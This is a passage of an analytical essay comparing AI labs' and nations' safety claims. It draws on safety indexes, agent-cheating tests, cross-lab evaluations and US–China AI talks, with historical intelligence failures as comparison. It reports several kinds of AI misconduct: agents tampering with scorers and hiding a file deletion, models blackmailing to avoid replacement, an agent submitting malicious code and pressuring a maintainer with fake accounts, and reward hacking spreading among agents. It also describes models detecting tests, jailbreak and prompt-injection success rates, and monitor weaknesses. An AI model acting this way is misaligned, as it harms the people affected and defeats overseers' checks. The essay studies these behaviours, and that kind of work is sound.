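The top three kept their order. Meta rose from fifth place to fourth, despite dropping to sixth in the edition in between, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Small changes in score mean little, because the institute replaced some reviewers and indicators during the year. Letter grades can also mislead, as when OpenAI went from a C+ in the winter edition to a C now but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points.

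The fall in xAI's score is too large to dismiss in this way. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company and cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale. xAI also didn't return the survey this time.

The institute isn't neutral about AI. It published the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe.

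A worried panel would probably grade every company harshly, so the low grades overall are weaker evidence than the differences between companies. But the panel could still favor companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe the way it does, as Anthropic's do. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for anyone to download, since their customers can add their own safety controls. The 2025 edition acknowledged a similar problem with grading Chinese companies on self-regulation and disclosure, which are less customary in China, where the government already regulates advanced AI.

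The index also relies heavily on what companies write about themselves, and the institute had to assume that their official reports were truthful. Companies may not follow even the policies they report truthfully. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated whistleblowers in ways that were inconsistent with their policies.

### How often do the models cheat?

Tests of the models themselves depend less on a company's word. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. An agent counts as cheating if, for example, it tampers with the program that scores its work or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*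 (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
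| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet the two span most of the range, so a company's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. A customer who chose Claude Opus 5 over Gemini 4 Neon because of Anthropic's reputation for safety would have got the model that cheated more.

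The developer matters to some extent, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But the test can't rank the best models precisely. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, itself an uncertain figure. So it is unclear whether Anthropic's best models really cheat less than Google's, though both clearly cheat less than Grok 4.7.

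The ranking of labs also changes with the hazard. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the hardest to trick this way. But an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards in one attempt, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

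Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It sells security services and private tests to AI developers, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organizations that trust it. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, and it publishes the results for each model. But it keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. One of Google DeepMind's models came last, so Gray Swan doesn't seem to favor every company it does business with, though a small bias toward OpenAI would be harder to detect.

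A model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although similar agents rarely cheated when working alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were also working as a group. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

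### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, with some of the models' usual external safeguards switched off. In August, both published reports titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. These reports are a good place to check whether labs, like partisans, judge a rival's conduct more harshly than their own.

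Anthropic compared four OpenAI models with its own Claude models and concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well or better overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help simulated users who wanted to do harm. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. In invented scenarios, models from both companies sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced.

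OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them good at putting a developer's rules ahead of a user's conflicting requests, but easier than its own o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking their safety rules. On questions designed to tempt a model into making up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70%. OpenAI's models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong. Which result is better depends on how much a user minds a refusal compared with a false answer.

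Neither lab was clearly harsher on its rival. Anthropic's finding that o3 did at least as well as Claude is especially credible, because the company had a commercial reason to find the opposite. Six months later, the two companies traded insults over Super Bowl commercials. The researchers may have been fairer than that because they had to apply the same tests to both companies' models and publish the results. They may also just have been polite, since each lab knew the other was about to publish a report on its models.

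Each lab's choice of tests could still have favored its own models. A lab that uses a test during development tends to fix the faults the test reveals, and its rival hasn't had that chance. OpenAI warned that an exact comparison would be unfair because each lab was more familiar with its own models. The results also can't be used to rank the two companies now, because both have since replaced these models with much more capable ones.

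### Does a lab see itself as outsiders do?

Anthropic publishes estimates of the danger from its own models, including the danger from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating to "low".

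METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training than in those limits. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

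The reviewers' only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it didn't remove anything. Outsiders who depend on a lab's own evidence tend to reach the lab's conclusion, so the reviewers' doubts are more informative than their agreement.

METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI that does AI research was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of danger. In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating but found the details less reassuring.

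A UK test allows a similar comparison. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents from OpenAI and Anthropic a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Agents from both companies took unauthorized actions, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

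TIC's en la Web's *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026) reports 19 unauthorized actions in ten of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's model. A single run can include several such actions, so these counts don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves eight times as often as OpenAI's model. OpenAI correctly replied that the test conditions didn't resemble normal use, but people who want to misuse an agent won't keep to normal use either.

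AISI and Anthropic published separate accounts in October. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 didn't attack less often after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had been more defensive in August, when it admitted the behavior but stressed that the model hadn't escaped its test environment.

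So by October Anthropic was judging its own model about as severely as an outsider would. It might have been more lenient if AISI hadn't already made the incident public. Outsiders seem to have contributed more by finding problems than by judging them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other times Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and came across the fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

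### What makes the comparisons unfair?

Counting known incidents is unfair to companies that disclose more, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. The headings of *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi, list several lapses from Anthropic's own report, including training a model on misaligned behavior and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored. A rival with the same lapses could have kept quiet about them. Grades based on documents may be too kind to companies that disclose more. The AI Safety Index, for example, gives credit for disclosure, and Anthropic's highest grade there was a B+ for sharing information.

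Different tests also give very different results. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked about the cheating afterwards, fewer than half of the models' answers described it as wrong.

Cheating rates also depend on how the instructions are worded. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Telling the models not to cheat, and threatening to fail them if they did, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four of the models cheated more after such warnings. That drop was larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test. A lab therefore can't show that its model is safer by comparing the model's rate on one test with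 a rival's rate on another.

Models may also notice that someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to tell tests from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. There is evidence that recognizing a test changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models misbehaved less when their reasoning showed they thought they were being tested.

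Progress is hard to interpret when models can detect that they are being tested. When AISI replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output also identified the scenario as a test more often. The newer models may be safer, or just better at detecting tests. If one lab's models detect tests better than another's, a comparison between them will favor the first lab. In its risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that its models notice tests more often than it believes.

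Tests can also be biased because many use an AI model as the grader. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the marks that nine models gave to more than 5,000 answers with human experts' judgments. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers too highly, as well as those of other models from the same family. This resembles own-side bias, though it may only mean that a model gives high marks to writing like its own.

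The study covered the quality of ordinary answers, so the bias may be smaller when the question is whether an agent broke a rule. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating and checked it against cases that people had identified, but warns that the monitor may have missed some. Anthropic used Claude to review the transcripts it searched, and its risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent.

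Errors of this kind could easily reverse a gap of a few percentage points, but they are much less likely to explain the largest gaps. If GPT-6.2 Astra really cheated as often as Grok 4.7, Gray Swan would have had to miss about 98% of its cheating to get 0.8%. No plausible grading error is that large, although a model that nearly always recognized the test could in principle hide that much cheating.

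### Would any lab handle much stronger systems safely?

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic probably cheat less than Grok 4.7, and both companies probably have better safety practices than xAI. Neither company has good evidence that it is safer than the other. Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index by 0.38 points on a roughly four-point scale, and OpenAI leads Gray Swan's cheating test by about three percentage points.

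The tests are much weaker evidence about systems far more capable than today's. No company got more than a D+ in the index's category for preparing to control such systems. One reviewer criticized companies for "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they hardly differ on the largest risks. METR's reassurance about Anthropic won't last, because it depended mainly on the limits of the company's models, which Anthropic is working to remove.

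According to The Decoder, AISI warns that even if the cheating rate stays the same, more capable models could find ways to cheat that do more harm and are harder to detect. If agents cheated on 0.8% of real tasks, they would cheat on 8,000 in every million, and a single case might be enough to cause a disaster if the agent had access to something important.

Tests just before release can also come too late, because companies use new models internally first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company.

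To persuade outsiders that it would be careful with stronger systems, a lab could say in advance which test results would make it stop. The institute's reviewers found that companies' safety frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

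## Are countries' fears about a rival's weapons and AI accurate?

Countries, like AI labs, often justify building something dangerous by saying that a rival would do worse with it. Nobody can check most of these claims about AI yet. But historians can check some fears about earlier weapons, because captured papers, defectors and opened archives have revealed what the rival countries were doing.

### Fears that were too great

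In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Research continued only on a small scale, and the Germans never got a reactor to work. American investigators learned from papers captured in Strasbourg in November 1944 how far behind Germany was. By then, more than 100,000 people were working on the American bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because there was no longer a German bomb to fear, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

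After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American analysts expected it to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) quickly. In August 1958 they thought it could have 100 by some time in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. A secret memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists how many missiles each agency had forecast in 1960:

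| Forecaster | Missiles by mid-1961 | Missiles by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The true number in 1961 was four, including prototypes, according to Military Wiki. Even the lowest forecast was more than 12 times that number, and the Air Force's was 50 times. In a declassified *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department, the majority estimated 140 to 200.

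The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile race, gave the highest forecast, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. That looks like own-side bias, but assumptions mattered too. British analysts, using much the same raw intelligence, came closer on ICBMs but did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The Soviets also encouraged the mistake. According to a later *National Intelligence Estimate*, from 1961, their propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

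Politicians and journalists went further than the analysts. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in his 1958 Senate race, and in 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop cited "classified intelligence" that the Soviets might have 1,500 missiles by 1963. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a set of papers that includes a 1968 draft, argues that the official estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. In September 1961 analysts cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 missiles, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. By then Kennedy was president and had asked Congress for ten more missile submarines. The false fear of a gap helped put the United States far ahead, which is one reason Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

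The error over Iraq did more harm. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies said with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and more than 100,000 Iraqis died in the war. Inspectors who later searched the country found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991. The analysts had some excuse, because they were wary of missing another weapons program. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much further along than anyone had thought. Saddam Hussein also liked to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons.

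### Fears that were too small

In July 1948, American analysts judged in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that the Soviets would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, and that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible". The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949. According to a CIA study, the forecast last appeared in a report five days before the test, but the National Security Archive describes a paper that repeated it about three weeks after the test, three days before President Harry Truman announced the explosion.

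Soviet secrecy made the question hard, but the National Security Archive also blames the analysts for giving the question little attention. They failed to consider a report that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making distilled calcium, which is used to produce uranium metal. The CIA study is less critical and notes that the analysts always stated their assumptions and warned readers not to rely too heavily on the estimates.

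The test badly shook the United States, which had believed it had years to spare. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. The Soviets tested their own thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, and this too came as a shock, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. After being surprised twice, analysts may have been more inclined to expect hundreds of missiles.

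Western governments made a worse mistake about the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviets blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments had little idea of the program's size until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. They had relied on a treaty that gave them no right to inspect, and had done little to prepare for a biological attack.

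The Soviets were making the opposite mistake about the Americans, who had ended their offensive program in 1969. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet program, believed the United States was cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and saw that they had been out of use for years.

Three cases of exaggerated fear and two of complacency can't show which mistake is more common, because people remember failed estimates that were followed by disaster, but few remember a correct report that a neighbor wasn't building a bomb. The cases also mostly concern one country's intelligence agencies. Research on war has a similar weakness, according to *jervis war and misperception*, adambrown.info's notes on an article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Scholars prefer studying wars to studying peace, so they know little about how accurately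 countries judge each other when no war happens.

### Is the rival frightened or aggressive?

A country can count a rival's missiles correctly and still be wrong about what they are for. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how such errors lead to war. The models involve opposite mistakes, but in both, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, a country adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the policy to make the other side comply.

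In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe. One arms itself out of fear, the other sees this as proof of hostility and arms too, and the first becomes more afraid. The usual example is the First World War. In the deterrence model, the rival does want to expand, and it takes concessions as a sign that nobody will resist. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, when, according to Good Authority, Neville Chamberlain's compromise over the Sudetenland convinced Adolf Hitler that Britain was unwilling to fight.

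A policy suited to one model tends to backfire if the other is correct, because threats alarm a frightened country and concessions encourage an aggressive one. Jervis didn't think either model was always right, and Good Authority summarizes his answer as "it depends".

The spiral works much like the subversion dilemma between political parties, so correcting each side's view of the other may help. But Van Evera points out in *Three Types of Spirals* that some spirals don't start with a mistake. A country may know that its defenses will threaten its neighbor and build them anyway because it feels it has no choice. Better information won't stop that kind of spiral, though an agreement both sides can check might.

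Frightened and aggressive rivals are hard to tell apart because they do many of the same things. Suppose an observer thinks a country is equally likely to be either. If 80% of frightened countries in its position would build up their arms, and 90% of aggressive ones would, then a buildup should raise her estimate that it is aggressive only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose that 60% of frightened countries would accept intrusive inspections and only 10% of aggressive ones would. If the country accepts, her estimate should fall from 50% to 14%, and if it refuses, her estimate should rise to 69%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why she can learn more from conduct that would be hard for one type of rival than from any amount of conduct that both would engage in.

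A country's response to a concession is good evidence of this sort. At Munich, Hitler got the mostly German part of Czechoslovakia and said he wanted no more. Six months later he occupied Prague, where most people were Czech. Fear and a wish to defend fellow Germans could not explain that. How a country acts when it is strong and unthreatened is also informative, since fear can't be the reason.

Even then, each side may read the same act differently. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) gives the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the House, which most Americans thought was consistent with the status quo and China regarded as a serious escalation. When China's defense minister said his country would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, the Americans heard an escalation, while the Chinese thought he was repeating an old policy.

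In *War and Misperception*, Jervis also distinguishes misjudging another state's goals from misjudging the pressures it is under. This distinction is useful for AI because a country that releases a dangerous system may not care about the danger, or may care but fear falling behind.

### What the two countries say about each other's AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so the free world had to build it before China did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party had the clearest path to a totalitarian state run with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using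 in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Some of these people have something to gain. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

Chinese officials complain mostly about exclusion. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes "technological monopolies" and using coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. It doesn't name the United States, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September 2026 summit in Washington, Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans wanted to talk only because they feared China was getting ahead. They also expected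 the United States to tighten its controls whatever happened at the talks.

Chinese views vary. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, a research center at Fudan University (2026) wrote that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising".

Both countries' warnings combine three fears, which need different evidence because one can be accurate even if the others are not. The first is that the rival government will misuse AI, for instance to spy on people or attack other countries. The second is that the rival's developers will be careless and build a system that causes unintended harm. The third is that whichever country gets the most powerful AI will dominate the other, even if it developed that AI carefully.

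### Misuse

China's government already uses AI against its own citizens. It requires chatbots to follow its censorship rules, and police in Xinjiang have used facial recognition and data analysis to pick out Uyghurs for detention. There is also some evidence of aggression abroad, which repression at home doesn't prove by itself. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations around the world.

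That campaign complicates Bessent's argument, because the hackers were using an American model, and a country's lead doesn't stop its rivals from using its products. Anthropic could at least close the accounts. But most leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are free to download.

China's fears of American misuse also rest on conduct. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much of the world's communications the National Security Agency was collecting, and in October 2025 China accused the agency of hacking the center that keeps its official time. The Pentagon has also insisted on being free to use AI for any lawful purpose. American courts, newspapers and elections restrain the government in ways that China's cannot, but they mostly protect Americans, so Chinese officials have little reason to find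 them reassuring.

### Carelessness

The best-known test of Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three versions of DeepSeek's models with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to obey an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on the American models.

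These are large gaps, but CAISI has an interest in finding them. Its parent department restricts chip sales to China and promotes American AI abroad. When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also chose which American models to include and left out xAI's and Meta's.

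An earlier test shows how much that choice matters. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models:

| Model | Country | Harmful prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | United States | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | United States | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | United States | 36% |
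| o1-preview (OpenAI) | United States | 26% |

DeepSeek did worst, but only four points worse than Llama, a difference of two prompts out of 50. The gap between Llama and o1-preview was much larger. The test doesn't show that Chinese models are uniquely unsafe, because Llama, which is made by the American company Meta, did almost as badly as DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's own assessment, which *Nature* published in September 2025, is close to Cisco's. The company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and roughly equal to GPT-4o's, and said that the filters on its service made the model much safer. CAISI tested copies it had downloaded, without those filters. Its test is therefore a fair guide to the risk from releasing the weights, since a criminal would also leave the filters off, but a poor guide to what users of DeepSeek's app will see.

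CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. It judged the model the most capable yet from China, though behind the leading American ones, and found that its answers were heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. That censorship is evidence of state control rather than carelessness, and if anything it shows that Chinese developers can restrain a model's answers when the government insists.

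Chinese evaluators have a national interest too. In July 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as helping with biological weapons and deceiving people. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", though many needed extra safeguards. It would be convenient for a Chinese laboratory to conclude that no country's models were especially dangerous, and for an American agency to conclude that China's were.

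China's written rules on AI are stricter than the US federal government's. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to carry out security assessments and register with the authorities, but much of this process concerns political content. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued a safety framework that discusses loss of human control over AI and the risk of AI helping people develop biological and nuclear weapons, but it isn't binding. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Few of them publish detailed tests for catastrophic risks before releasing a model, whereas the leading American labs usually do.

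The fear that Chinese developers are less careful therefore has some support, especially when they are compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. There is much less support for a general difference between China and the United States, since the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to companies on three continents, including the American company xAI. These tests are also a poor guide to how any lab, Chinese or American, would handle much stronger systems.

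### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic had made a more detailed accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

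Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, because labs everywhere distill their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competitors. If Anthropic is right, whoever opened thousands of false accounts knew they were breaking the rules. American labs are poorly placed to complain, though, since they trained their own models on books and websites without the owners' consent.

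How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is less certain. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic can see what an account asked Claude but not how a Chinese company used the answers.

The accusation bears more on honesty in business than on safety, though a company that copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards. It also gives reason to doubt that China is about to take the lead, because a company that learns mainly from a rival's model can catch up cheaply but will find it harder to get ahead.

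### What did the 2026 talks settle?

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start official talks on AI. The first took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The visit ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but on September 26 both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

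The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report on the meeting by China's state news agency, Xinhua, does not mention this agreement. According to the report, Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The table compares the two sides' accounts of both meetings.

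| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| The name of the dialogue | Both sides will say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" | Xinhua calls it a dialogue on AI |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xinhua reports only Xi's general call for human control |
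| Sharing ways to test models before release | Bessent expected it | Not in Xinhua's reports |

The military agreement may still be real, since leaders sometimes agree privately on things their governments leave out of public statements, and Xi's general appeal is consistent with it. But Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only a "major military operation", which is a much narrower promise. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. If it requires only that a human be involved, a commander could comply by approving a list of a thousand targets in a minute.

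The evidence for the incident channel is stronger because both governments announced it. But no one has said publicly who will staff it or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In these talks Xi sounded keener on restraint than Trump did. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These statements are weak evidence that China would be more careful. A country that is behind has good reason to ask for rules that would slow the leader, and it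 can do so in a speech without giving anything up.

The Americans tightened their chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Each of Jervis's models fits these restrictions. They deny China a weapon if it is an aggressor, but if it is mainly afraid of American domination, they confirm its fear and give it another reason to build its own chips. Chinese commentators had correctly predicted before the September summit that the Americans would add more controls.

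### Which fears have evidence behind them?

The fear of misuse has the strongest evidence on both sides, because each government has already done some of what the other fears. But surveillance with today's tools doesn't prove that either government would use future ones for permanent tyranny or conquest. To argue that China would, Americans rely mainly on the nature of its regime. This is reasonable, because a one-party state has fewer people who can refuse an order or expose a secret, and the Soviet biological weapons program shows what such a state can hide. But the regime's nature is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is, since American analysts missed the Soviet dictatorship's anthrax and also believed it had missiles that didn't exist.

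The fear of carelessness rests partly on tests, which show real differences between companies and a smaller, less certain one between countries. But the claim that China's government would let its labs lose control of AI is an assumption. The Communist Party has a reason to be careful, because it wants very much to stay in control. But officials in a system that punishes bad news may hide a failure until it is too late to fix.

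The fear of domination has the least evidence behind it. It assumes that the country that wins the AI race will gain an advantage its rival can't make up, and will use that advantage to subdue the rival. The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, or even to stop the Soviets from building a bomb. But this is a single case, from a time when the United States had few bombs and a war-weary public, and a superintelligent system might be far more useful to a government than a bomb it was afraid to drop. The precedent still counts against assuming that whoever comes first will automatically dominate, though it doesn't refute the fear.

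The incident channel could provide better evidence of each government's intentions than anything discussed so far. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and sooner or later a Chinese lab will probably have an equally embarrassing failure. A government that promptly warns its rival about its own accident gives up some secrecy and prestige, which a country bent on domination would be reluctant to do. If both governments stay silent after an incident that later becomes public, each will have more reason to distrust the other than it has now.

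## How accurate are the rival camps in the AI risk debate?

The researchers and writers who argue over AI's dangers fall into roughly four camps. Most of them don't control any of the technology they warn about, whereas labs and governments control at least some of it, so they predict what will go wrong if the people in charge follow a rival camp's advice.

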